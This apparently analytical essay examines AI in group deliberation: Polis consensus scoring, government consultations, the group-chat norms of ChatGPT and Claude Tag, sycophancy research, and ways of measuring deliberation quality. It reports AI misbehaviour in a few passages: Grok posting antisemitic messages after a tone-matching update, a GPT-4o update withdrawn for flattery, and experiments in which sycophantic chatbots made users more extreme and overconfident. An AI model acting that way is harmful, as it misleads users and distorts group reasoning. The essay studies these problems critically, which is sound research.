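Polis participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which prevents arguments from turning nasty but also stops anyone from asking for a reason.

The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, such as 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. It then uses principal component analysis to reduce each row to a point on a two-dimensional map, preserving as much of the variation in votes as possible. People who vote alike appear close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups. The groups depend only on votes, so people of different ages or parties can end up together. Polis needs no language model for this, and Enríquez and colleagues note that it works in real time.

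To find common ground, Polis estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement and multiplies the estimates:

Score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2) × …

A₁ is the number of people in the first group who agreed with the statement, and N₁ is the number in that group who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards one half when few people have voted. Suppose a town uses Polis to discuss closing its high street to cars, and voters fall into two groups, with 98 people who mostly favour closure and 38 who mostly oppose it.

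| Statement | Agree, first group | Agree, second group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street every day | 94 of 98 | 1 of 38 | 70% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Let delivery vans in before 10 a.m. | 64 of 98 | 29 of 38 | 68% | 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49 |

The two statements are almost equally popular overall, but the one about delivery vans scores about ten times as high because both groups mostly accept it. A small group has as much influence on the score as a large one, which protects minorities but can give a few people something close to a veto.

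The score can mislead when few people have voted. If only two people from each group had voted on a third statement and all four agreed with it, it would score 3/4 × 3/4, or 0.56, and rank above the one about delivery vans. Organisers therefore need to check that enough people from every group have voted on a statement before treating it as common ground. Bland statements can also score well, which can create the illusions of consensus that Connor warned about.

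### Finding agreement or writing it

Polis finds agreement among statements that people wrote themselves, while the Habermas Machine generates new statements for them to endorse. With Polis, everyone can see that a person proposed the idea and how each group voted on it. But Polis can't find a compromise that nobody has written. Closing the high street only at weekends might win over both groups, but they can't vote on it until someone submits it.

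Generated statements can supply that missing compromise and combine ideas that no single person would have put together. As with the Habermas Machine, though, people may endorse a statement because it is fluent or vague. *Beyond Moderation* describes Dynamic Deliberation, in which AI writes consensus statements and participants vote on them between rounds of discussion. People can then reject a bad draft and respond to it in the next round.

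Konya and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. They asked Americans how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Software identified answers with support across social divides, and GPT-4 turned them into draft policies, which experts and the public then revised. The final policies had 75% to 81% support overall, and at least 70% in every demographic group they examined, including both main parties. The process took about two weeks and cost around $10,000.

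These figures show that the process can produce popular policies quickly and cheaply, but not that the public's contributions made the policies popular. Guidelines written by a few sensible experts in an afternoon might have been just as popular. A fairer test would have the same people rate both versions without knowing who wrote them.

A similar test could compare AI-written compromises with the best statements that participants write themselves. Organisers could add the compromises to a Polis conversation, without labelling them during the vote, and see which scored higher across groups. They would need to tell participants beforehand that some statements might come from an AI. They could also ask participants what they thought each winning statement would require the council to do. If supporters and opponents of closure gave different answers, the statement would have hidden their disagreement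 rather than resolved it.

### What governments have tried

Governments mostly use AI to process what people have written, not to join their discussions. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a review, carried out with the OECD, of 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. The most common were analysing contributions, answering questions through virtual assistants and translating. Most of the experiments discussed so far test live AI facilitators and AI participants, which citizens are less likely to encounter.

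In 2024, more than 18,000 people took part in a Finnish consultation that the innovation agency Sitra ran on Polis, about 27 times as many as attended the citizens' parliament. But a large number of participants doesn't make a consultation representative if people choose whether to join. The citizens' parliament selected volunteers from a random sample to match the population, but people under 35 still made up 39% of participants, compared with 24% of the population.

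Also in 2024, an AI tool in Cambridge, England, roughly halved the time needed to analyse responses to a public consultation. This compares AI with human analysts, but only on speed. Officials would also need to know whether the tool left out unusual views more often than human analysts do.

In July 2025, officials in Washington, D.C. used the deliberation.io platform at a public session on AI in government. According to the Stanford Daily, the city's technology office said the main conclusion was that citizens want AI to help them deal with the government. The article mentions no comparison group, and people who attend such a session may like AI more than other residents do. *Testing Deliberative Technologies to Identify Optimal Use* (Smith, 2025) describes a smaller trial in which student volunteers tried four tools, including Polis and deliberation.io. Trials like this can reveal practical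 problems, but students who volunteer to test software are a poor guide to how the public would use it.

Stanford's platform also hosted events in 2025 on waste in Tunisia, AI in Brazil's public legal aid, and AI agents in India and the United States. Gelauff and colleagues describe only one of the events they list for that year, the one in Nepal, as a randomised comparison. A government already has to recruit and survey people, so the cheapest improvement would be to invite two random samples and give only one of them the AI tool.

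### Will people come if an AI runs the discussion?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 Germans, chosen to match the adult population, about 12 tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each person read descriptions of six of the tasks, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to humans. After each description, they said how interested they would be in taking part in such a deliberation and how good they expected it to be.

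People were less interested in taking part when an AI performed the task, and they expected a worse discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI benefits society or who tended to see human qualities in machines, and larger among those who worried about AI's risks. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that attitudes to AI could create a new divide in participation, in addition to the familiar gaps between people with more and less interest in politics.

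The survey asked people about an imaginary session and did not measure whether they attended a real one. Each person also saw both AI and human versions of the tasks, which may have drawn attention to the difference. An invitation that only briefly mentioned an automated speaking queue might put off fewer people.

People who have used automated moderation seem much happier with it. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants rated Stanford's platform at least as highly as earlier participants had rated events with human moderators. In the charity experiment, people preferred rounds with an AI facilitator to rounds without one.

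These findings don't necessarily conflict. The Germans compared an AI with a human, while the charity groups compared an AI with no help. Someone could reasonably prefer a human moderator but still want an AI if the alternative was nobody. The people who rated the AI had also agreed to take part in an online study or event, so those who most disliked the idea may never have been asked. Using an AI moderator may also change people's views of it. Someone who expects it to judge their opinions might relax on finding that it mostly keeps time. None of these studies asked the same people before and after they had used an AI moderator, so we can't tell from them how much experience changes minds.

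In the Finnish experiment, 237 people took part in the automated groups and 234 in the online groups with human moderators. If the organisers had assigned equal numbers to each and told people in advance who would moderate, this would suggest that automated moderation did not put people off attending. Organisers could test this directly by randomly splitting a sample in two, telling one half in the invitation that a human would moderate and the other half that an AI would, and comparing how many turned up.

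Uneven attendance would distort a discussion most when the subject is AI, as it was in many of the platform's recent events. If people who distrust AI are more likely to decline a discussion that an AI moderates, those who attend will already be more favourable to AI than the full group invited. Organisers could detect this by asking everyone they invite for their views on AI before revealing how the discussion will work, then comparing the answers of those who attend with the answers of those who don't.

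## What rules do today's AI assistants follow in group conversations?

Most groups that use AI will probably add a general assistant to an existing chat rather than use a facilitator built for an experiment. That assistant will follow norms its developer chose. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published many of these norms. The published norms cover when the assistant speaks and who can give it instructions, but include little about what it should do when members disagree.

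### ChatGPT in a group chat

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes group chats that people join through a shared link. ChatGPT follows the discussion and decides from the context whether to respond, but OpenAI gives no criteria for that decision. Anyone who wants a reply can mention ChatGPT by name. Users can also set custom instructions for each group, such as instructions about tone.

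In group chats, ChatGPT doesn't use its memories of individual users or form new ones. If Piotr had complained to it privately about Northside, ChatGPT couldn't tell the other tenants or use the complaint to decide whom to question. This protects Piotr's privacy, but it also means ChatGPT has no information about the tenants beyond what the group has written.

However, when someone adds people to an existing conversation, the group chat begins as a copy of it. If Ruth had built a case for Northside with ChatGPT and then invited her neighbours, the group chat would begin with only her side of the argument in its history.

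At launch, the model ChatGPT used depended partly on the subscription of the person it was answering. Two members could ask the same question and get answers of different quality, which gave paying members a small advantage in an argument. OpenAI has since retired those models and may have changed this rule too.

One of OpenAI's rules applies to the group as a whole. If any member is under 18, ChatGPT reduces sensitive content for everyone. OpenAI also suggests using ChatGPT as "an impartial referee" to settle a friendly debate, but doesn't explain how ChatGPT should treat the two sides.

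### Claude in a Slack channel

Claude Tag puts Claude into channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), everyone in a channel shares one Claude and can see what it is working on. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds*, Claude answers every direct message and normally answers replies in any thread it has joined. Elsewhere in a channel, it answers unprompted only if it judges that a message warrants a reply. Any member can tell it to wait for a mention, or can remove it from the channel unless an administrator has restricted removal.

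Members of a group conversation with Claude can redirect one another's requests without permission. In Anthropic's example, Jordan asks Claude to list the remaining tasks for a product launch. Sam later tells it to include some vendor quotes, and Claude does. If Claude then posts the result in another channel, a line under the post names the last person to address Claude in the thread, which would be Sam even though Jordan started the task.

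Claude's memory also belongs to the channel. Anthropic says that Claude saves some facts without being asked, including the channel's decisions, and that any member can change or delete them. This could help a group that keeps reopening settled questions. But someone has to judge when a discussion has become a decision. If Ruth and Omar agree on Northside and Claude records that as the tenants' choice, Piotr will have to challenge a written record as well as two neighbours.

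| | ChatGPT group chats | Claude Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks without a mention | When it judges that the context calls for a reply | In threads it has joined, and in channels when it judges a reply useful |
| Who can instruct it | Group members | Any channel member, within limits set by administrators |
| What it remembers | Nothing from members' personal memories, and no new memories | Notes for each channel, plus some shared across the workspace |
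| Published rule for members who disagree | None in the launch announcement | None in the user guides |

### Grok in a public thread

On X, anyone can bring the chatbot Grok into a public thread by tagging it. The person who tags it may want support in an argument, while everyone else reading may treat the reply as a neutral ruling, even though the other side never agreed to have Grok as a judge.

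A norm of matching a conversation's tone can lead an AI assistant to join in when the conversation is hostile. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI, which developed Grok at the time, blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update added an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

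### Deciding when to say nothing

Claude Tag originally used a small classifier that decided from each new message alone whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) shows why this failed. In its example, one engineer posts a theory about a bug, another posts relevant evidence, and neither asks for help. The messages suggest an investigation only when read together.

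In August 2026, Anthropic removed the classifier and let Claude consider the whole channel. Claude now chooses between four actions:

- It replies directly if the answer is short, verifiable and new to the channel.
- It starts longer work in a separate thread.
- It passes the message to a task already under way.
- It says nothing.

Anthropic grades these choices on criteria such as how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better placed to answer. The last criterion is good for deliberation, since an AI that answers first can discourage a member who knows more from speaking. But the criteria mostly suit work with checkable answers. In the roofing chat, nobody has asked for a fact and there is no task to start, so Claude would probably stay silent while the tenants hired Northside. None of the four actions is specifically about inviting a quiet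 member to speak. The tenants could add that norm by telling Claude to check for missing views before the group decides.

Claude also stops reading channels where it has nothing to add. According to Anthropic, one limit is about 100 top-level messages since Claude last posted, after which it stops reading new ones until someone mentions it. If members argue at length without needing Claude's help, it could therefore have stopped reading by the time they settle on an answer.

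Anthropic reports that the new version is "roughly 30% better" at deciding when to respond unprompted, but gives no method. Very different kinds of behaviour could produce that figure. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 messages deserve a reply, and that the old system missed 30 of them and wrongly interrupted 70 times, for a total of 100 mistakes. A new system that missed all 50 and wrongly interrupted 20 times would make 70 mistakes, or 30% fewer, without ever speaking when it was needed. An assistant that never spoke would make only 50. To make the figure meaningful, Anthropic would have to report missed replies and unwanted interruptions separately.

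In *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025), Liu and colleagues tried another way to decide when an AI should speak. Their system silently generated possible remarks throughout a conversation and shared one when its simulated motivation to do so was high enough, similar to the scoring threshold in the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues. People judged its turn-taking more appropriate than that of a version that predicted who would speak next. But an AI can time its remarks well without improving the group's decision.

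### Rules written for one person

Both companies also have general rules that apply beyond group chats. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should give balanced answers by default, but users can request an argument for one side (OpenAI, 2025). It should not flatter people, tell white lies or change its account of the facts to suit someone's opinion. It can push back against a bad idea but should respect the user's final decision. OpenAI also said, when describing an earlier version, that models should avoid steering users with an agenda and help them make their own decisions.

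OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the spec in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes cover teenagers, false premises and openness about a model's limits, among other things, but not group conversations. The spec is partly a statement of aims, since OpenAI acknowledged in the October version that its models did not yet fully follow it.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with deep political and moral differences. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but it should state clear facts plainly even when they are unwelcome. Claude should also never flatter people or tell white lies, and it should protect people's ability to reason for themselves. One reason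 given for this restraint is that a model that nudges everyone it talks to could influence society far more than one person could.

These rules make sense for a conversation with one person, but several become unclear when more people join. Suppose Ruth asks for the strongest case for Northside. If she were alone, she would get the one-sided argument she requested. In the group chat, her three neighbours also read it, and for them it is a content intervention they didn't request, from an assistant that appears neutral. The assistant could reduce the problem by saying that Ruth asked for the argument and offering to make the opposing case.

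The rule "Respect the user's final decision" is ambiguous when three tenants have decided and a fourth has not. An assistant that stops raising objections once a majority agrees would help groups end discussions too early, but if it continues until everyone agrees, any one member could keep the discussion from ending.

Under the October spec, a user's explicit instruction can override the default rule against misleading people. A user can therefore ask for invented statistics in a satirical article without being misled, because they know the statistics are false. In a group, though, other members might believe statistics that one member asked the assistant to invent. The default rule does cover third parties, and OpenAI's usage policies separately restrict deception, but a group assistant needs a clearer principle, such as that no member can permit the assistant to mislead another.

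### When members want different things

The Model Spec, OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, resolves conflicts mainly by ranking instructions by their source. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, followed by instructions from the company, developers and users, in that order. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the instruction with higher authority wins. This ranking doesn't settle a dispute between two users, such as Ruth and Piotr, because they have the same authority.

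For instructions at the same level, the October 2025 spec lets a later one replace an earlier one that it contradicts. With one user, this simply means that people can change their minds. Applied literally to a group, it rewards whoever speaks last:

1. Piotr asks the assistant to list the objections to each firm before the vote.
2. Omar, who is in a hurry, tells it to leave out the objections.
3. The assistant follows Omar, because his instruction came later.

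Piotr hasn't changed his mind, but the rule treats the second message as if he had. The spec's message format makes this mistake easier because it labels a message as coming from a "user" and has no separate field for which user wrote it. An application could put names in the text, and under the spec, models should also look for conflicts and consider the purpose behind instructions. ChatGPT may therefore handle this case better than the literal rule suggests, and OpenAI may also give it unpublished instructions for group chats.

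Claude Tag has a clearer hierarchy but a similar gap. Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* says that a channel's written instructions outrank its memory. Members can usually edit both, although Anthropic notes that an administrator can restrict who edits the instructions. If Piotr saves a note telling Claude to raise objections and Omar deletes it, both have acted within the rules. The guides encourage members to redirect one another's work, which suits colleagues who want the same outcome better than those arguing over what it should be.

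The constitution goes further than either product's user guide by allowing for several users with different authority, such as one who is in charge of a project's design and another who controls its budget. Claude should take account of those roles if the business deploying it explains them. This would help a company where people have defined responsibilities, but not four tenants with equal votes, since there is no senior member for Claude to follow.

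Enríquez and colleagues propose that everyone in a public deliberation should have the same opportunity to contribute and be heard, and that no individual, elite group or bot should dominate. This principle would help groups whose members have equal standing, but OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's guides don't include it. An assistant could apply it by letting members control how it answers their own requests but not other people's. Omar could ask for a shorter answer to his question, but he couldn't stop the assistant from answering Piotr's. If members disagreed about a change that affected everyone, the assistant would state the conflict and ask the group to choose.

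### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI to tell people what they want to hear. It can mean praising a weak idea or selecting true facts that support what someone already thinks. The second kind is harder to spot because every sentence may be accurate.

In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effect. People still preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them less biased.

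The experiments also found that two parts of sycophancy had different effects. One-sided facts caused most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that stopped complimenting people but kept choosing facts to suit them would therefore seem less sycophantic and still cause much of the change in their views.

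Sycophancy can also affect how people treat one another. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more and rated its answers more highly. If two committee members each consult a sycophantic assistant before a meeting, both may arrive less willing to compromise.

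Developers can create this tendency by accident when they train models on human approval. A common method uses a reward model like the Habermas Machine's, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but 60% of the time raters choose the one that agrees with them. The reward model would learn to score the agreeable answer about 0.4 points higher under the same formula, because 1/(1 + e^−0.4) is about 60%. Training then pushes the assistant towards higher-scoring answers, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant unless something counteracts it.

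In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another training signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Approval could have a different effect in a group because members want to hear different things. In the roofing chat, a message praising Northside might please Ruth, Omar and Jo, while a question about unfinished jobs might please only Piotr. A model trained on all four people's ratings would learn to side with the majority. If it learned only from the person it was answering, it might agree with Ruth and then with Piotr a minute later. Everyone in the chat could see the model switch sides, but siding with the majority would look like a fair summary of the group's view. It would also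 strengthen the early agreement that causes groups to fail in hidden profile tasks.

Neither Rathje and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues put a sycophantic AI into a shared discussion, so these predictions need testing.

### Have these rules been tested on groups?

Neither company's announcements or user guides report any tests of how these products affect group decisions. The experiments described earlier tested rules similar to some of the published ones, but with other systems and instructions.

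| Published rule | Closest evidence from groups | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Speak when the context calls for it | In the hiring experiment, an AI that chose its moments helped more groups agree on the right candidate | Whether the timing caused the gain |
| Speak only after a mention | None | Whether silence protects or harms a group's reasoning |
| Stay neutral on contested questions | In the charity experiment, facilitators told not to add ideas did not clearly improve consensus, and may have shifted some money | Whether the companies' neutrality rules prevent steering |
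| Don't flatter people | Yan and colleagues compared supportive and contrarian AI teammates, but the contrarian was also rude | Whether an honest, polite assistant improves decisions |
| Let a later instruction replace an earlier one | None | Whether the last speaker gains influence |
| Share one editable memory | None | Whether a recorded decision discourages people from reopening it |

The rule about later instructions would be one of the easiest to test. Researchers could give groups a hidden profile task and have one member, working for the researchers, tell the assistant to stop raising objections. In half the groups, the assistant would obey the latest instruction. In the rest, it would point out that members had asked for different things and let them decide. Researchers could then compare how many groups of each kind found the best option, to see whether asking the members was worth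 the interruption.

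## How can the effects on group reasoning be measured at scale?

Few real decisions have a known right answer, so comparing norms across thousands of groups requires other measures in addition to accuracy. An AI can do well on any of these measures, including accuracy, without helping anyone reason.

| Measure | What it records | How a bad system could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Whether the group picks the option that all the facts favour | Announce an answer, so that the group is right only when the AI is |
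| Facts shared | How many separately held facts come up | Have everyone paste in their notes, whether or not anyone reads them |
| Discourse Quality Index (DQI) | Justification, respect and constructiveness | Suggest stock phrases such as "I see your point, but" |
| Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) | Whether members' preferences fit their reasons | Teach everyone the same story linking reasons to options, true or false |
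| Opinion change | How far views move, and which way | Supply one-sided facts |
| Equality of speech | How evenly members share the talking | Ration everyone's turns, including those of the one person who knows something |
| Equality of influence | Whether some members' views count for more in the outcome | Split the difference between all the opening views and ignore the evidence |
| Members' ratings | Satisfaction, trust and perceived inclusion | Flatter everyone and finish early |

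Two experiments have already produced this kind of disagreement between measures by accident. In the city experiment, the AI got groups to share more facts but didn't improve their choices. In the charity experiment, members praised an inclusiveness that didn't show up in the message counts.

It is harder to measure how much a member influences a decision than how much they speak. If the tenants' decision matches Ruth's opening view, she may have dominated the others, or she may just have been right. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by choosing at random which member receives the decisive fact. If groups use the fact less often when a quiet or junior member has it, they are judging the speaker as well as the fact, and a good norm should reduce that gap.

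The DQI is hard to use as a single score. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the index has no standard procedure for combining its categories. If researchers add up the category scores, the total won't change when an AI makes every message one point more respectful and one point less well justified.

### Do people's preferences match their reasons?

Niemeyer and Veri designed the DRI for questions with no right answer. It measures whether members who agree about the reasons also agree, to the same extent, about what to do. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, sets out the calculation:

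1. Before and after the discussion, each member rates some 20 to 40 statements about the issue and ranks a few policy options.
2. For every pair of members, the researcher calculates how similar their ratings are and, separately, how similar their rankings are. Both figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and around 0 for unrelated orders.
3. The researcher takes the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign, and averages it over all pairs.

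DRI = 1 − 2 × average gap

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl rank five plans for the high street.

| Pair | Reasons, before | Options, before | Gap, before | Reasons, after | Options, after | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Carl | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ben and Carl | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At first, Ana and Carl share many concerns but want nearly opposite things. The average gap then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so the DRI rises from −0.2 to 0.6. They can score well without agreeing. If their correlations were −0.5 for both reasons and options, their gap would be zero, because they would disagree about the street as much as they disagree about what matters.

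Random answers can also score above zero, because two correlations close to zero are also close to each other. Veri (2026), in *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, simulated people who answered at random and got average scores of 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. For comparison, the score of a real group of 16 people in Winterthur, Switzerland, rose from 0.22 to 0.54 when they deliberated.

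Those simulations used a different calculation from the one above. They correlated each statement with each option across people, then compared one half of the group with the other. With the pairwise formula, group size doesn't affect the score on average, but the number of options does. If people rated 30 statements at random, the score would be about 0.1 with five options and nearly 0.4 with ten. So if an AI made Ana, Ben and Carl lose interest and answer at random, their score would probably rise from its starting value of −0.2.

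Veri's correction gives less weight to cases in which both correlations are below 0.2, which lowers the random scores to 0.13 and −0.09. The printed formula multiplies the gap between the correlations by this weight, which would shrink the gap and raise random scores. The reported results fit a version that weights the closeness of the two correlations instead, so anyone who uses the correction should check which version their software applies. The free software package *deliberr* (2025) calculates the DRI and runs permutation tests, which reshuffle the data to show what chance alone would produce.

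The survey is the main obstacle to using the DRI widely. Each topic needs its own statements, which researchers usually draw from long interviews and press coverage. Flechtner (2025), in *Automatic generation of DRI Statements*, used software to sort news articles by theme and a language model to draft the statements for a Swiss citizens' assembly on healthcare costs. This saves labour, but whoever picks the articles influences which reasons the survey covers. Few people would complete 30 ratings twice for every decision in a work chat, so the DRI suits a sample of groups better than all of them.

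### Comparing chatbots with Deliberative Polls

Measuring opinion change is useful only with a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes the standard that a chatbot should move people's opinions in roughly the same direction as a Deliberative Poll on the same question did.

They took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave, and some concerned taxes, voting rules or climate policy. They recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after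 the conversation.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after the chats with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively related for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), but the relationship was not significant among people who had talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the resemblance. That is probably right, but the travel condition had only a third as many people, so its averages were noisier. A significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in the other also don't establish that the conditions differ, so a direct test of the difference would be better evidence.

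Average opinion shifted in the same direction after the chats as in the original polls, but the effects on disagreement differed. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls and hardly changed after the chats. The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the political polls and widened slightly with the chatbots, though not significantly more than in the travel condition. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' sycophancy may explain the difference, since political opponents are less prone to it.

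Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt openly state in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that the benchmark depends on a value judgement. They assume that opinions change in Deliberative Polls mainly because of good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. They also have to assume that a different random sample would have moved in much the same way. The 2007 poll in Sofia casts doubt on the first assumption, because more people agreed afterwards that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease". A chatbot that pushed Bulgarians the same way would score well on this benchmark.

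Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to maximise the score. A model could move people in the same direction as the poll by using faulty arguments, and a developer who knew the published results could train it to do so. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern, but they don't treat a perfect correlation as the goal. The benchmark seems worthwhile if it is used this way, as a warning.

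Every conversation in the study was between one person and one chatbot, so participants never heard each other's objections, learned facts that only another participant knew, or had to reach a decision together. A model that scored well could still favour whoever speaks first in a group or leave the minority's views out of its summary. Researchers could extend the benchmark by having small groups discuss the same proposals, with an AI in half of the groups, and comparing both sets of groups with the Deliberative Poll. These groups would also be more comparable to the poll than one-on-one chats are, because a Deliberative Poll is a group discussion too.

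### Can a language model mark the discussion?

Human coders can't read transcripts from thousands of groups, so large trials will depend on language models to score them (LLM judges). Puschmann et al. (2026) tested several freely downloadable models on German-language comments about climate change on X. They chose the one with the best balance of accuracy, size and efficiency, and used it to score 64,223 comments. They measured civility and reason-giving, as well as features the DQI doesn't cover, such as emotion and storytelling. They report that the models can identify these features reliably, even though they are hard to detect and some are rare.

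Overall agreement with human coders is a poor test of a judge's reliability when the quality being measured is rare. If human coders find a personal story in 5% of comments, a judge that never detects one still agrees with them 95% of the time. More useful measures are the share of real stories that the judge finds and the share of its reported stories that are real.

The results on X also show why it matters which qualities are scored. Public speakers mostly wrote civil, reasoned comments, while other users were more often rude but engaged more with one another. A judge that scored only whether comments were civil and reasoned would rate a series of polite speeches above an argument in which people answer each other.

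Another way to check judges is to compare several models. Shizgal and colleagues had models from different developers score 100 transcripts of Israeli parliamentary committees, using different scoring guides. The models' scores agreed more when they used guides that Gemini had written after reading some of the transcripts than when they used guides based on theory. But Shizgal and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not show that the scores are valid. When they compared the scores with a separate model's verdicts on short exchanges, which human annotators had validated, all the guides did about equally well, so the greater agreement had not brought the scores closer to that standard. The models could also agree on wrong scores because they share a bias, such as scoring long, balanced messages too highly.

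Random mistakes by a judge mostly increase the number of groups a trial needs. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with groups' true quality, a real effect of d = 0.3 shows up as about 0.21, and the trial needs roughly twice as many groups. Mistakes that differ between conditions are more serious, because adding groups doesn't remove them. If a judge overrates phrases that people pick up from an AI, a trial with 10,000 groups will produce a narrow confidence interval around the wrong effect size.

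Human coders should therefore score a random sample of transcripts from every condition, without knowing which groups had an AI. If the judge gives higher scores than the humans do only to groups with an AI, the judge is biased, and the trial's estimate of the norm's effect needs correcting. The judge also shouldn't give a group credit for messages that the AI wrote.

### Can AI groups stand in for people?

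Simulated groups would be much cheaper to study than human ones. Okuhara and Ito (2025), in *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, had an AI facilitator and three AI participants agree on one meaningful way to enrich one's life. They made the facilitator high or low on one of five personality traits, such as agreeableness or openness, and scored the discussions out of 10 with an adapted version of that index.

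Typical scores were between 8.20 and 8.50 for every facilitator personality, and the differences were not significant in the overall test. Critical, sceptical facilitators scored slightly higher than agreeable ones (8.40 against 8.20, p = 0.03). However, this was one of five comparisons, so the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.01. The results also cover only six discussions for each personality, while the methods section describes three.

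Okuhara and Ito suggest that AI discussions dampen the effects of personality. Another possibility is that the agents were too well behaved for any facilitator to improve on them, since respect scored about 9 in every condition. Real groups include people who are bored, offended or afraid of their manager, and a norm for facilitators exists largely to deal with them. If a simulated Piotr always volunteers what he knows about Northside, the simulation can't show whether asking him helps.

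Flechtner's 2026 study is larger and compares AI groups with people. It covers 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In a third of the runs, which served as a baseline, the agents did nothing except answer the survey twice.

| | AI groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality, on an automated version of the DQI (out of 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
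| Gain in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views at the start (average distance between members' answers) | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity during the discussion | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The AI groups sounded about as deliberative as people, but their reasons and preferences became only slightly more consistent, even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The comparison is a little unfair because the AI groups had two rounds of discussion, while citizens' assemblies last much longer and hear from experts. It is still good evidence that a high score for discussion quality doesn't guarantee a similar change in reasoning.

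In a pilot with 60 discussions, Flechtner gave each agent a set of values drawn from real assembly members' answers. This made the agents' starting views more diverse than people's, at 27.7, but their DRI did not improve.

Simulations can still catch faults before people encounter them, such as a facilitator that interrupts constantly or reveals its instructions. After validating their simulation against human data, Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to screen each new model with simulated users and run a human experiment only when the simulation gives an unusual result. For groups, a good first test would be whether a simulation predicts that facilitation fails in the city task and works in the hiring task. A simulation that can't do this might miss a harmful norm, and nobody would run the human experiment that could reveal it.

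### How many groups would a trial need?

Suppose researchers compare groups that have a norm with groups that don't. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of groups they need in each condition is

G = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The payments below are for groups of three at $10 per person, which is what Li and colleagues paid for half an hour, before bonuses.

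| Effect | Equivalent change in the share of groups that choose correctly | Groups per condition | Groups in total | People | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.3 | 50% to 65% | 175 | 350 | 1,050 | $10,500 |
| d = 0.1 | 50% to 55% | 1,570 | 3,140 | 9,420 | $94,200 |

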